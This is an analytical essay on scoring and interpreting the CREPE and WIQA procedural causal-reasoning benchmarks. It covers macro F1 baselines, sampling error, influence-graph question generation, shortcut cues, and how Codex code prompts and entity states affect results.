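For a single class, such as "less likely", precision is the share of the model's "less likely" answers that are correct. Recall is the share of the true "less likely" steps that the model finds. F1 is the harmonic mean of precision P and recall R:

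F1 = 2PR / (P + R)

F1 is the harmonic mean of precision and recall, which stays close to the smaller of the two, so a model can't get a good F1 by always giving one answer or by giving it only in obvious cases. Macro F1 is the plain average of the three F1 scores.

If 80 of 100 labels are "equally likely", 12 are "more likely" and 8 are "less likely", a model that always answers "equally likely" has a precision of .80 and a recall of 1 for that class. Its F1 for the class is therefore 1.6 / 1.8 ≈ .889. Its F1 for each of the other two classes is zero because it never gives those answers, so its average F1 over the three classes is .889 / 3 ≈ .296.

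A second model labels all 20 changes correctly but also raises 20 false alarms, ten in each direction. It has the same accuracy as the first, 80 out of 100. Its F1 is .857 for "equally likely", .706 for "more likely" and .615 for "less likely", which gives a macro F1 of .73.

The share of labels that are "equally likely", p, can also be calculated from the majority baseline. Zhang and colleagues report a baseline of .297 on the development set, so the F1 for "equally likely" must be three times that, or .891. Solving 2p / (1 + p) = .891 gives a p of about .80. This matches the file, where 583 of 727 labels are "equally likely".

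There is more than one way to answer without reading the item, and the choice affects which scores look impressive:

| Strategy on the development set | Accuracy | Macro F1 |
|---|---|---|
| Pick one of the three labels at random | .33 | .26 |
| Always answer "equally likely" | .80 | .297 |
| Guess each label as often as it really occurs | .66 | .333 |

Zhang and colleagues list the first two baselines, with .262 for random labels, but their text calls .297 "chance". They do not consider guessing each label at its true rate. With that strategy, the precision, recall and F1 for each class all equal the class's share of the labels. The three shares add up to 1, so the average F1 is .333. One can show with calculus that, over many items, no other way of guessing blindly does better. That makes .333 the highest of these baselines, and the early models that scored about .34 or .35 on the development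 set barely beat it.

The classes have equal weight, so a third of the total score depends on the 58 "less likely" labels. The development set has ten times as many "equally likely" labels, so missing one "less likely" step lowers its class's recall ten times as much as missing an "equally likely" step does.

### How far luck can move a score

If a model finds a share r of the n items in a class, the standard error of that share, a measure of how much it would vary from one sample of items to another, is

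√(r(1 − r) / n)

About 95% of the time, the measured recall lies within 1.96 standard errors of the value that an endless supply of similar items would give. The paper's count of 180 test changes would leave about 90 for each changing class. With 90 items and a measured recall of .60, the standard error is .052 and the range runs from .50 to .70. Such a model might find half of the changes or more than two thirds of them. With the numbers in the published files, the ranges are:

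| Class | Items | Range for a recall of .60 |
|---|---|---|
| Less likely, development set | 58 | .47 to .73 |
| More likely, development set | 86 | .50 to .70 |
| Less likely, test set | 114 | .51 to .69 |
| More likely, test set | 230 | .54 to .66 |

These ranges are too narrow because the formula treats every item as independent. Several events often share a procedure, and a model that misreads one step may get all of them wrong. For example, two test events are about whether readers of a book report learn about the protagonist and about the antagonist, and both have the same labels. At the extreme, if items came in pairs that a model always got both right or both wrong, the 114 items would carry only as much information as 57 independent ones, and the range would widen to .47 to .73. A better method is to repeatedly draw random samples of whole procedures, with replacement, and measure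 how much the score varies between samples.

The same caution applies to small differences between methods. Two of Zhang and colleagues' prompts scored .624 and .667 on the development set, but their order reversed on the test set, where they scored .626 and .609.

When two models answer the same items, the best evidence for comparing them comes from the items that only one gets right. Suppose one model finds 68 of the 114 "less likely" steps and the other finds 80. If only one model is right on 20 items, the higher-scoring model is right on 16 of them and the other on 4. Chance alone would produce a split at least that uneven about once in 85 tries. If only one is right on 60 items, the split is 36 to 24, and chance would produce one at least that uneven about once in six tries. The totals are the same in both cases, so a paper that reports only totals doesn't give readers enough information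 to judge the difference.

Narrowing the range around a recall of .60 to five points either way would require about 370 independent items in the class. Getting that many "less likely" labels would require writing more than 450 procedures, if they yielded those labels at the same rate as CREPE's test procedures.

### Finding a change and naming its direction

A model can fail on a changing step in two ways. It can miss the change, or it can notice the change and get the direction wrong. Macro F1 mixes the two. Imagine 1,000 labels, with 800 "equally likely" and 100 in each of the other classes, and two models that never raise a false alarm:

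| | Changes found | Direction right, when found | Macro F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model A | 50% | 100% | .76 |
| Model B | 100% | 64% | .76 |

If a procedure made several pans hot, model A would miss the change in half of them. Model B would detect every change, but about a third of the time it would classify touching the pan as safer than before. Model A needs to improve at identifying what a step does, while model B has trouble inferring how the resulting state affects the event.

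For one of their systems, Zhang and colleagues scored separately how well it found the changes and how well it gave their direction. Adding a chain of thought to a code prompt, which presents the procedure as a program, raised macro F1 for direction from .805 to .954. They concluded that the remaining difficulty was finding the changes. The overall score could not have shown this, because the best of these prompts scored .667 on the development set, and a model that found every change but guessed the direction at random would score the same.

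Direction has only two labels, so blind guessing scores about .5, and .805 is less impressive than it would be with three labels. Scoring direction only on changes the model found makes sense, because otherwise every missed change counts against it twice. The number of changes found has to appear next to the score, since a model that reports only the most obvious changes will usually get their direction right.

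The annotators seem to have disagreed about what counts as a change. In the procedure for painting a house, each coat of paint makes it "less likely" that one can touch the wall without a stain, even when the wall is already wet from the previous coat. In a procedure for painting a picture, the wet background makes it "more likely" that a touch will ruin the canvas, but painting the subjects on top leaves it "equally likely". Either rule is reasonable, but the items don't show which one the writer used, so a model will lose marks for detection through no fault in its reasoning. Guidelines for a new test should set the rule in advance, for instance by counting a change only when the state goes from one named value to another.

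### The human score

People scored .868 on the development set. Nobody measured human performance on the test set, because Zhang and colleagues withheld its labels during all their experiments. That made sense during prompt design, because it kept the designers from seeing the labels. Once the prompts were final, somebody else could have collected human answers and scored them.

The missing human score on the test set matters because .868 reflects labeling errors and honest disagreement as well as the task itself, and different writers produced the test labels. A model that scores .80 on the test set matches people if they would also score .80 there, but not if they would score .90. The paper also doesn't report who the people were or how many took part, so it isn't clear whether .868 describes a typical careful reader or a colleague who knew the project well.

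For a new test, several people who had no part in writing the items should answer them independently. Scoring whether they detect a change separately from the direction they give would show if most of their disagreements are about whether anything has changed, as the two painting procedures suggest. If so, part of the difficulty that Zhang and colleagues found in detecting changes comes from the labels rather than the model.

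## Generating test items from influence graphs

WIQA is much larger than CREPE because a program wrote its questions. Tandon and colleagues asked crowdworkers to fill in 2,107 influence graphs for 379 short paragraphs. The program turned the graphs into 40,695 questions, about 19 per graph.

An influence graph is a directed graph in which each node describes a change, such as "the waves are bigger". Each edge has a plus sign if the first change causes or increases the second, or a minus sign if the first prevents or reduces the second. The edges have no weights, so the graph records the direction of an influence but not its strength.

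### Five answers make a graph

The paragraphs came from ProPara, the dataset of science paragraphs. The one on beach erosion has five sentences: wind creates waves, the waves wash onto the beaches, they hit rocks, tiny parts of the rock break off, and the rocks become smaller. For each paragraph, the researchers wrote the final outcome in advance, here more or less erosion by the ocean. The worker then answered five questions:

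1. What change X would have an intermediate effect Y that leads to this outcome?
2. What would the opposite of X lead to?
3. What else would bring about the opposite of Y?
4. What situations could cause X?
5. What situations could cause the opposite of X?

X had to be a change to something in the paragraph, such as the wind blowing harder. Its causes could come from anywhere, so a worker might name a storm, which the paragraph doesn't mention. Tandon and colleagues call changes to things in the paragraph in-paragraph and other changes out-of-paragraph, but the boundary is loose. In the released data, a question about a sterile female rabbit counts as in-paragraph, presumably because the paragraph mentions a female rabbit, but not sterility.

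The graphs record what crowdworkers believe, which isn't always scientifically correct. In the volcano example on the workers' instruction screen, a winter storm keeps the magma cool and so leads to fewer eruptions, but surface weather doesn't have these effects.

### Multiplying the signs

Every path through a graph gives one question, with the change at the start of the path as the cause and the change at the end as the effect. The possible answers are "correct", "opposite" and "no effect". The path from storms to beach erosion has three hops:

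| Hop | From | To | Sign |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | during storms | the wind is blowing harder | + |
| 2 | the wind is blowing harder | the waves are bigger | + |
| 3 | the waves are bigger | more erosion by the ocean | + |

The answer is the product of the signs along the path. Here (+)(+)(+) = +, so the answer for storms resulting in more erosion is "correct". A path from "the wind isn't blowing" has a negative edge to "the waves are bigger", followed by the same positive edge to more erosion. The product is (−)(+) = −, so the answer is "opposite".

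Two negative edges in a chain cancel out. Hugging Face's *Dataset Card for "wiqa"* gives a three-hop item about the life cycle of rabbits: "suppose the female is sterile happens, how will it affect LESS rabbits." One chain that yields the published answer is that sterility prevents pregnancy (−), pregnancy leads to baby rabbits (+), and baby rabbits work against "LESS rabbits" (−). The product of the signs is positive, so the answer is "more" (the options in the released files are "more", "less" and "no effect"). Here "more" means more of "LESS rabbits", that is, fewer rabbits, so a person who understood the biology could still easily answer "less".

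### When two paths conflict

Storms might also pile seaweed against the rocks, cushioning them from the waves. The product of the signs is negative along that path and positive along the path through the wind, so we can't tell from the signs alone which effect is larger.

The signs of the edges can't always tell us whether the total effect is positive or negative. In the simplest model, the strength of a path is the product of the strengths of its edges, and the total effect is the sum over the paths. Suppose, using invented numbers, that the path through wind and waves has strengths .9, .8 and .5, which multiply to .36. If storms bring seaweed with strength .6 and seaweed reduces erosion with strength .4, the second path contributes −.24, and the total is .12, so storms increase erosion. If seaweed reduces erosion with strength .7 instead, the second path contributes −.42, and the total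 is −.06, so storms reduce erosion even though every edge has the same sign as before.

Such conflicts shouldn't arise inside a single WIQA graph, because the five questions sort all the changes into two groups. One contains X, its causes, its effect Y and the outcome that Y leads to, and the other contains their opposites. Positive edges connect changes in the same group and negative edges connect changes in different groups, so every path between the same two nodes has the same sign. Conflicts can still arise between graphs, because each paragraph has five or six, and one worker might think of wind where another thinks of seaweed.

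This structure also lets a model answer correctly without identifying the intermediate steps in the path. It only has to recognise that the two ends are in the same group, and for storms and erosion, it could learn this from any text that says storms wear away beaches.

### "No effect" questions and the filter

A graph contains only influences, so it can't supply questions whose answer is "no effect". Tandon and colleagues created these by pairing an out-of-paragraph change from one paragraph's graph, such as "more wildfires", with an effect from another paragraph's graph, such as more erosion by the ocean. Occasionally the change did influence the effect, which made the label wrong.

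To remove such errors from the test set, the researchers had five workers answer each question independently and kept the 88% of questions on which at least three agreed. Krippendorff's alpha, a measure of agreement that is 0 at chance level and 1 when everyone agrees, was 0.6 before filtering. A majority is fairly easy to reach with three possible answers, since five people guessing at random would reach one 63% of the time, though often not on the graph's answer. The researchers did not filter the training questions this way, so those still contain the wrong labels.

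Borrowing gives models an easy cue. Wildfires and ocean waves rarely occur in the same text, so a model can answer "no effect" whenever the two halves of a question are about different topics. A harder item would pair erosion with a change on the same beach that doesn't affect it, such as darker sand.

### The 2019 results

Tandon and colleagues fine-tuned BERT on the training questions, once with the paragraphs and once without them. They also tried a rule that uses only a short list of words. If both halves of a question contain words like "more", or both contain words like "less", the rule gives "correct". If one has "more" and the other "less", it gives "opposite", and if it can't classify them, it picks an answer at random. The table shows the percentage of test questions that each answered correctly:

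| | In-paragraph | Out-of-paragraph | No effect | All |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Number of questions | 935 | 1,598 | 1,460 | 3,993 |
| Word rule | 76.3 | 53.6 | 0.3 | 39.4 |
| BERT without the paragraph | 60.3 | 43.7 | 84.2 | 62.4 |
| BERT | 79.7 | 56.1 | 89.4 | 73.8 |
| People | – | – | – | 96.3 |

The human score comes from three people who each answered the same 100 questions. It is probably a little too high, because the filter had already removed the questions people disagreed on most.

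Removing the paragraph is an easy way to test how much BERT relies on it. Without it, BERT could tell which process a question was about only from the question itself, yet it still answered 62.4% of the questions correctly. Tandon and colleagues concluded that BERT had learned something about cause and effect in its earlier training. It may have, but nearly half of its correct answers were to "no effect" questions, which a model can answer by noticing that the topics don't match. BERT answered about half of the other questions correctly without the paragraph and 65% with it. The paragraph raised accuracy most on in-paragraph questions, by 19 points, and least on "no effect" questions, by 5.

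The word rule is more worrying because it came within four points of BERT on in-paragraph questions without any knowledge of the world. Its total score is low only because it almost never answers "no effect". A system that recognised every borrowed question and applied the word rule to the others would score 75.9%, higher than BERT, with no causal reasoning. This doesn't prove that BERT worked this way, but its total score doesn't rule it out.

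Another way to look for shortcuts is to hide the cause and leave only the effect. *What-if I ask you to explain* (Rajagopal, Tandon and colleagues, 2020) included a baseline of this type. Any above-chance accuracy without the cause must come from patterns in how the workers and the program worded the effects.

### What the number of hops shows

Because each question comes from a path, its hop count is known exactly. *EIGEN* (Madaan, Rajagopal and colleagues, 2020) reports that BERT's accuracy was 71.6% on one-hop questions, 62.5% on two-hop and 59.5% on three-hop. Accuracy fell faster with hop count when BERT didn't have the paragraph. Tandon and colleagues suggest that direct effects are more likely to appear in the text that models learn from, so indirect effects may require reasoning along the chain.

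The drop from one hop to two is more than four standard errors, so it is unlikely to be due to chance. But the drop from two to three is only a little over one standard error and could well be due to chance.

It's also doubtful that BERT was chaining. If it built three-hop answers from separate one-hop judgements, each right 71.6% of the time, it would get all three right in .716³ ≈ 37% of cases. Some wrong chains would still give the right answer, because two reversed signs cancel out, but even if every mistake was a reversed sign, the total would be only 54%, below BERT's actual 59.5%. BERT may often have linked the two ends directly, as a person might link storms with erosion. Or its mistakes may have been concentrated in certain graphs, which would leave more chains completely right than this calculation assumes.

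Questions with different hop counts also differ in where their paths start and end. The longest paths start with the causes of X, which workers mostly took from outside the paragraph, and BERT generally did much worse on out-of-paragraph changes. A fairer comparison would use only questions with the same type of starting point. Madaan and colleagues trained a model to generate the effect at the end of a path and found three-hop effects easier to generate than two-hop ones, because the final node always has the form "more" or "less" of something in the paragraph.

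### Two tests of consistency

Accuracy treats each question separately. Tandon and colleagues also checked whether a model's answers fit together, in two ways.

Transitivity consistency compares a model's answer about a whole path with the product of its answers about the individual hops. If a model answers that stronger wind leads to bigger waves and that bigger waves lead to more erosion, it should also answer that stronger wind leads to more erosion. With three possible answers, a model that guesses at random will be consistent a third of the time.

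Disjunctive consistency means giving opposite answers to questions about opposite effects. If harder wind makes the waves bigger, it can't also make them smaller, so a model should answer "correct" to one question and "opposite" to the other. Two questions with three answers each allow nine combinations, and only two are consistent, so random guessing would be consistent 2/9 of the time.

Both versions of BERT were far less consistent than people on these measures. A low transitivity score is good evidence against chaining, because a model that derived its answers about long paths from its one-hop answers would be consistent even when the one-hop answers were wrong. A high score is weaker evidence for chaining, since the model might have learned the three facts separately. A model that answered "correct" to everything would also have perfect transitivity consistency, because plus times plus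 is plus, but its disjunctive consistency would be zero. The disjunctive measure exposes such models, but it does not test chaining, since each of its questions can be a single hop.

The survey *Empowering LLMs with Logical Reasoning* (2025) still lists the lack of transitivity as a weakness of language models, but its example is from 2022. A question-answering model answered yes when asked whether a sparrow is a bird and whether birds have feet, but no when asked whether sparrows have feet. The survey also describes a remedy that Asai and Hajishirzi tried in 2020. They derived a training question linking a tsunami to weathering from two others: whether a tsunami makes wood more moist, and whether moister wood means more weathering. They also penalised inconsistent answers during training. Their system reached 78.5% on WIQA.

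### Later systems

Madaan and colleagues trained GPT-2 on the influence graphs to generate new influences, then gave these to BERT along with the paragraph. They report that accuracy rose from 73.8% to 76.9%, although their scores by question type average 76.1%. The generated influences raised accuracy by eight points on out-of-paragraph questions, which concern events the text doesn't mention, but lowered it by six points on in-paragraph questions.

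Zheng and Kordjamshidi (2022), in *Relevant CommonSense Subgraphs for "What if..." Procedural Reasoning*, instead took links from ConceptNet, a large graph of everyday knowledge, and reached 80.1% accuracy. By number of hops, accuracy was 81.0%, 72.3% and 70.4%, each about ten points higher than BERT's. The outside knowledge probably accounts for little of this improvement, because the same two researchers had already scored 80.2% without any in *Relational Gating for "What If" Reasoning* (2021). That system used a network that picks out the key entities in the question and the paragraph and relates them in pairs. Many ConceptNet links also have no sign, so a link such as "nutrient is related to soil" can help a model identify that a change is relevant, but not whether its effect is positive or negative.

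Scores from this period may not be comparable because there are two test sets. The original has 3,993 questions, while the public release has 3,003, with far fewer one-hop questions and a larger share whose answer is "no effect". Always answering "no effect" gets 36.6% on the original and 41.8% on the public release. The best scores on the public release were about 83%, from larger models. Rajagopal and colleagues' system scored 82.1%; they trained it both to answer the question and to identify the sentences through which an effect travels.

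The graphs have also helped with a task in which a model judges whether new evidence strengthens or weakens a conclusion. *Improving Neural Model Performance through Natural Language Feedback on Their Explanations* (Madaan, Tandon and colleagues, 2021) used them to train a model that generates graphs for this task. About 70% of the generated graphs contained repetition, but after a second model corrected them, adding them to the input improved accuracy by at least 1.2 points.

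There appear to be no published WIQA scores for models from 2024 onwards. Vashishtha and colleagues, for example, cite the dataset but don't test models on it. The 2019 scores are weak evidence about current models, which are far more capable than BERT. New scores would also be hard to interpret, because the questions and answers have been public for seven years. *A Critical Review of Causal Reasoning Benchmarks for Large Language Models* (2024) argues that a good test should be open-ended and should prevent models from recalling answers from their training data, and WIQA meets neither condition.

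*Caliper* (2026) continues the idea behind the test with the paragraph removed. It takes questions from CLadder, a set about small causal systems, and replaces the meaningful names with placeholders while keeping the causal graph and the probabilities. The model then has to rely on the description without using everyday knowledge, whereas removing the paragraph leaves it with only everyday knowledge. Placeholders wouldn't work on most of WIQA. If "storms" became "blicks", nothing in the paragraph would connect blicks with wind, and the question would have no answer.

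### Compared with writing by hand

WIQA's advantage in precision is smaller than its size suggests. Its 3,993 original test questions come from 41 paragraphs on only 12 topics, and BERT's accuracy ranged from 43% on solar eclipses to 76% on blood. The standard error of its average accuracy is about 2.6 points when topics are treated as the independent units, compared with about one point when every question is treated as independent. Reading the paragraph raised accuracy on evaporation from 42% to 67% but made no difference on solar eclipses, so a different 12 topics could have led to a different conclusion about how much reading helps. A designer with a fixed budget would do better to add topics than to take more questions from each graph.

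Graphs are better for controlling the number of hops in a question. A researcher can take one-, two- and three-hop questions from the same graph and compare a model's answers about the whole chain with its answers about the parts. CREPE's items all follow the pattern of step, state and event, and their writers did not record how much further inference each one needed.

Hand-written items are more natural than generated ones. "My feet get wet by wearing the sneakers" is a little awkward, but people seem more likely to wonder about that than about how a sterile female affects "LESS rabbits". The workers' own phrases do add variety to the generated items. In a sample of 100 questions, Tandon and colleagues found that about 45% of the changes needed common sense to interpret, and about 15% of the in-paragraph changes used different words from the paragraph, such as "bee" for "insect".

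The template also suits some procedures better than others. Rajagopal and colleagues point out that WIQA flattens cycles, so more adult rabbits can't lead back to more mating. When Tandon and colleagues derived explanations from the graphs, they assumed that each sentence of a paragraph promotes the later ones. This holds for erosion but not for one of their own paragraphs, in which somebody switches a flashlight on, completing the circuit and lighting the lamp, and then switches it off, breaking the circuit. Such reversals are common in recipes and household tasks. CREPE can handle gloves that go on in the first step and come off in the last because each step has its own label, whereas a WIQA question has a single answer for the whole process.

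## Giving the model entity states before it predicts events

CREPE records the entity state behind each change in an event's likelihood, so researchers can give a model the first hop, from the step to the state, and test whether it then gets the event right. Zhang and colleagues ran this experiment on models from 2022 and early 2023. They first tested the models without any states, then had two of them work out the states themselves, and finally gave the same two models gold states, which people had annotated. All their scores are macro F1.

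### Plain text prompts

Most of the models were versions of GPT-3, a family of language models from OpenAI:

| Model, with a text prompt | Development set | Test set |
|---|---|---|
| T5 | .343 | .343 |
| T0 | .336 | .337 |
| text-curie-001 | .346 | .356 |
| GPT-3 curie, fine-tuned on StrategyQA | .341 | .346 |
| text-davinci-002 | .350 | .533 |
| text-davinci-003 | .424 | .423 |
| ChatGPT | .470 | .462 |
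| People | .868 | – |

Guessing can score .33 on the development set, so the first five models showed little sign of causal reasoning there. Text-davinci-003 and ChatGPT, both new at the time, did better. Zhang and colleagues confirmed text-davinci-002's test score of .533 but couldn't explain it, and that score complicates every comparison with the model.

The prompts caused some of the difficulty. One prompt lists the steps for washing hands and asks how likely it is at each step that somebody can hear running water. The model picks one of four answers from "very likely" to "unlikely", and the researchers compare each answer with the previous one. If the model answers "very likely" for applying soap and "unlikely" for the next step, turning off the tap, its label for turning off the tap is "less likely".

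Each label therefore depends on two answers. Suppose a model answers yes or no at each step, is right 80% of the time, and makes its errors independently. It labels a real change correctly only when both answers are right, which happens .8 × .8 = 64% of the time. When nothing changes, it wrongly reports a change 32% of the time. With CREPE's mix of labels, its macro F1 would be about .54. A model that is right 90% of the time would score only about .71.

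The wording also varied between models. ChatGPT answered yes or no and had no solved examples in its prompt, so it could not report that a likely event had become even more likely. The question for T5 and T0 began "Is that okay that", followed by the event. Wet feet can be likely without being okay, so the T5 and T0 scores are weak evidence about causal reasoning.

Practice on factual multi-hop questions didn't help. StrategyQA is a set of such questions, each broken down into smaller ones. For example, the question of whether more people today are related to Genghis Khan than to Julius Caesar is broken down into a comparison of how many children each had. After fine-tuning on this set, the curie model still scored about .34. This fits Zhang and colleagues' view that changing states pose a separate problem from fixed facts, but the result comes from one fairly weak model.

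### Writing the procedure as a program

The best results came from Codex, a version of GPT-3 that OpenAI trained on public program code as well as ordinary text. Zhang and colleagues gave it each procedure as a Python program. This is the one for the sneakers, with explanatory comments added and some of the original ones left out:

```
class Wash_Sneakers:              # the goal
    # Init                        # before the first step
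    # Remove shoelaces
    # Rinse
    def __init__(self, event0):
        self.event0 = event0      # the event: my feet get wet
    def remove_shoelaces(self):   # first step
        self.event0.change = "equally likely"   # first answer
    def rinse(self):              # second step
        self.event0.change = "more likely"      # second answer
```

The class is named after the goal, the comments at the top list the steps, and each step is also a function. Codex received three complete programs of this type, then a new one that stopped at the end of the `__init__` function. It wrote the remaining functions, and the researchers read its answers from the lines that set `change`. Nobody ran the program. The layout only served to make the procedure resemble Codex's training data.

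The "Init" line gives the starting point that the first step is compared with. *Fine-Grained and Coarse-Grained Causal Reasoning in Procedural Texts* (Xu, 2023), a thesis by one of CREPE's creators, explains why one is needed, using the event of wearing the sneakers outside. Removing the laces in the first step makes the event less likely if they were on at the start, but changes nothing if they were already off. The printed text prompts have no such starting point.

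With this prompt Codex scored .585 on the development set and .591 on the test set, well above every model with a text prompt. Zhang and colleagues then changed parts of the program to find out what mattered:

| Version of the code prompt | Development set | Test set |
|---|---|---|
| Original | .585 | .591 |
| No comments repeating the event | .576 | .555 |
| Nested functions instead of a class | .568 | .572 |
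| No comments listing the steps | .377 | .352 |
| Flat variables, with no class or functions | .338 | .341 |

The first two changes made little difference. The last two may have changed more than the layout, so they may be weaker evidence that the layout matters than they appear, though Zhang and colleagues call the hierarchy of procedure, steps and events "critical".

The comments at the top may have been the only place where the steps appeared in Codex's prompt. If the prompt still ended at `__init__` after the researchers deleted those comments, Codex had to generate the steps itself, and a drop to .377 is unsurprising. If the prompt included the name of each function, the drop is harder to explain, because Codex would have lost access only to the later steps, and the correct label depends on the steps so far.

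The flat version turned every step into a separate multiple-choice question. Codex had to answer with a position in a list, such as `Options[0]` for "more likely", instead of writing the words. The printed example also states the result of each step, such as the sneakers being damp after the rinse. If the test items included such sentences too, Codex had help with the first hop and still did no better than blind guessing. The missing hierarchy or the awkward answer format could explain this result.

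### The model and the prompt changed together

The rise from about .35 to .585 has more than one possible cause, because Zhang and colleagues changed the model and the prompt at the same time. Two of the four combinations needed to separate them have no published score:

| | Text prompt | Code prompt |
|---|---|---|
| text-davinci-002 | .350 / .533 | worse than Codex, no figure |
| Codex | no figure | .585 / .591 |

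(The first number is for the development set and the second for the test set.)

Training on code probably doesn't explain the gap by itself, because text-davinci-002 was also trained on code. OpenAI built text-davinci-002 from the Codex model that scored .585 and fine-tuned it on human demonstrations. The prompts also differ. With the code prompt, the model predicts the change in likelihood directly, while with the text prompts it gives the likelihood at each step and the researchers compare the answers. This difference could explain some of Codex's advantage.

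*Exploring the Curious Case of Code Prompts* (Zhang, Dugan and colleagues, 2023) tested all four combinations on 12 other tasks. It compared text and code prompts using Codex, text-davinci-002 and the original GPT-3, which had no special training on code. Switching from text to code prompts raised Codex's score by 10.5 points at putting two steps of a how-to guide in order, but lowered it by 2.6 points at matching steps to goals, although both tasks came from the same website. Code prompts beat text prompts on three tasks for Codex, three for the original GPT-3 and five for text-davinci-002. Code prompts can therefore help even a model without code training, but the type of task did not predict where they would.

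One of the 12 tasks was to predict entity states in OpenPI, the dataset of everyday how-to guides. Code prompts lowered Codex's score from 37.3 to 36.4 and text-davinci-002's from 35.6 to 31.3. So any benefit from the code format on CREPE probably didn't come from making models better at working out states in general.

### Four sources of states

Zhang and colleagues had Codex write the states in two forms. In the "soft" form, the state is a sentence, and Codex gives its change before giving the change in the event (with the comments reworded here):

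```
def rinse(self):
    self.event0.subevent.change = "more likely"   # state: the sneakers are wet
    self.event0.change = "more likely"            # event: my feet get wet
```

In the "hard" form, the state is a variable with a value:

```
def rinse(self):
    self.sneakers.wet = True
    self.event0.change = "more likely"
```

The soft and hard forms both express a chain of thought in code. In the soft form, Codex has to judge the state at every step, while in the hard form it writes a state line only where something changes.

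It isn't entirely clear how much of the soft version Codex itself wrote. According to the description of the experiment, Codex received the program up to the first step, which would include a line naming "The sneakers are wet" as the relevant state. If so, Codex didn't have to work out that wetness matters. For the hard version, Xu describes the model as creating the entity itself.

The third source was CREPE's own annotations, and the fourth was a separate model that Zhang and colleagues had trained on OpenPI. The scores for Codex were:

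| States | Development set | Test set | Change from no states (test) |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | .585 | .591 | – |
| Predicted, as sentences | .624 | .626 | +.035 |
| Predicted, as variables | .667 | .609 | +.018 |
| Gold | .715 | .722 | +.131 |
| From the OpenPI model | .553 | .496 | −.095 |

### Why the OpenPI states did harm

*A Dataset for Tracking Entities in Open Domain Procedural Text* introduces OpenPI, which seems like a natural source of entity states. It contains 29,928 state changes for 4,050 steps, each giving an entity, an attribute and the values before and after. Zhang and colleagues fine-tuned a GPT-3 model on this data and used it to predict the state changes in CREPE's procedures. They then converted the predictions into CREPE's format, so a pan going from cool to hot became "hot: more likely" and "cold: less likely".

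They conclude that existing datasets for tracking states may not be sufficient for this kind of causal reasoning. That may be true, but the way they selected states could also explain the low score. They kept only changes to entities that the event mentions. For the event "there is a sizzling sound", this rule discards both the water and the hot oil, which cause the sizzling. They also drew five candidates at random for each step, to save space in the prompt. If a step had ten candidates, the relevant one would be missing half the time. And as they describe it, the OpenPI model works from the goal and a single step, so it cannot infer that the sneakers were already wet.

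The data also has problems. *OpenPI-C* (2023), a cleaned version, had three annotators check each text, starting with whether it was a procedure.

### Did GPT-3 ignore the gold states?

Text-davinci-002 gained little from reasoning in words. It scored .359 on the development set and .379 on the test set with a chain of thought, and .342 and .345 when it generated and answered its own follow-up questions. Adding gold entity states to the follow-up method raised its scores only to .351 and .380. Zhang and colleagues conclude that models trained on code can use entity states, unlike standard language models.

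The evidence for this is thin. Text-davinci-002 descends from Codex, so it isn't a standard model in the paper's sense, and the paper reports no gold-state scores for text-davinci-003 or ChatGPT, the two strongest models with text prompts. The effect of gold states is also unclear because text-davinci-002's test score without any states, .533, is unexplained. If that score is right, the model did far worse with gold states and follow-up questions than with a plain question. If it is wrong, gold states made almost no difference.

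The low scores weren't just due to unlucky examples in the prompt. Zhang and colleagues repeated the chain-of-thought test on the development set with five random choices of examples and got scores from .327 to .359, averaging .337. The number of examples mattered more, with scores of .245 for one example, .348 for two and .359 for three.

### How much the states helped Codex

States written as variables raised the plain code prompt's score by .082 on the development set but by only .018 on the test set. States written as sentences raised the score by .039 on the development set and .035 on the test set. The researchers chose their prompts using the development set, so the test scores are more reliable.

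The standard error of a test score near .6 is at least about .016, so an improvement of .018 could easily be chance. Only an item-by-item comparison of the answers could show whether it is. The .035 improvement for sentences is more promising but not conclusive, and the .131 improvement for gold states is too large to be chance.

However, gold states gave Codex more than the first hop. They also identified which attribute mattered, so it didn't have to choose wetness over colour or cleanliness. They showed where changes occurred too, because in the hard form a state line appears only at a change. A model that marked a change at every state line and guessed the direction at random would score about .66, compared with Codex's .72.

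That makes the gold-state score less impressive than it looks. Codex was good at direction when it noticed a change, so it should have scored far above .72 if it had also taken every gold line as a sign of a change. Codex probably ignored many of the lines. The result shows that supplying states can improve predictions about events, but it doesn't separate the effect of causal reasoning about those states from the effect of being told which steps to look at.

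### Missed changes

With a chain of thought, Codex mainly had trouble finding the changes and seldom got their direction wrong. Xu found that Codex wrote no state line at many steps where the event's likelihood changed, so its chain of reasoning never started. Of the 74 entities it did name, 71 were relevant to both the step and the event. On the steps where it wrote a state change, its F1 was .85.

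Xu compares the .85 with the human score of .87, but the human score covers every step, while the .85 leaves out the steps where Codex missed the state change, which are presumably harder. The hard form may also have encouraged omissions, since leaving out the line is the normal way to show that nothing happened. The soft form requires a decision at every step, and comparing how many changes Codex missed in each form would show whether this helps.

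The thesis suggests that the cause may lie in the training data, because people seldom write down the obvious effects of an action. Removing the laces from a shoe leaves the eyelets empty and the tongue uncovered, but a guide to washing sneakers wouldn't mention either. The texts a model learns from would therefore describe many actions but few of their effects. This explanation is plausible, although Xu did not test it on CREPE.

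Zhang and colleagues also checked whether three features of the items made them harder:

| Items in the development set | Macro F1 |
|---|---|
| Procedures of up to 7 steps | .700 |
| Procedures of more than 7 steps | .629 |
| Step mentions the relevant entity | .481 |
| Step doesn't mention it | .496 |
| State makes the event more likely | .482 |
| State makes the event less likely | .461 |

The last four scores are lower because they leave out the "equally likely" steps. The researchers were surprised that Codex did no worse when a step didn't mention the entity, such as "rinse" with no mention of sneakers. But the development set has only 144 changes. If each group has about half of them, chance alone could produce a difference of .15 between them, so the researchers could have missed a real effect of moderate size.

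### Evidence since then

The Codex results are hard to check because OpenAI withdrew general access to the model in March 2023. Tests on other tasks and models partly support the advantage of code prompts. *Code4Struct* (2022), which tested models on extracting an event's participants from a text, found that code prompts beat two kinds of text prompt at assigning participants their roles when the model saw at least five examples. The exception was text-davinci-003, the newest model in the comparison.

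*Code Prompting Elicits Conditional Reasoning Abilities in Text+Code LLMs* (2024) reports that code prompts did better than text prompts containing the same information in 11 of 15 comparisons on questions about rules and conditions. The average margin was 8.5 points in those 11 comparisons and 4.2 points in the four where text prompts did better. On one set of questions, Mistral never chose "not enough information" with text prompts, but did with code prompts. Something similar could happen with "equally likely" on CREPE, so anyone comparing formats should report how often each format leads to each label.

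The most direct follow-up uses CREPE itself. Zhang, Xu and colleagues (2023), in *OPENPI2.0*, tested gpt-3.5-turbo, the model behind ChatGPT at the time, by asking it for the change in likelihood without any solved examples:

| States that the model predicted first | Development set | Test set |
|---|---|---|
| None | .348 | .362 |
| All entities | .392 | .369 |
| Only the most important entities | .402 | .370 |

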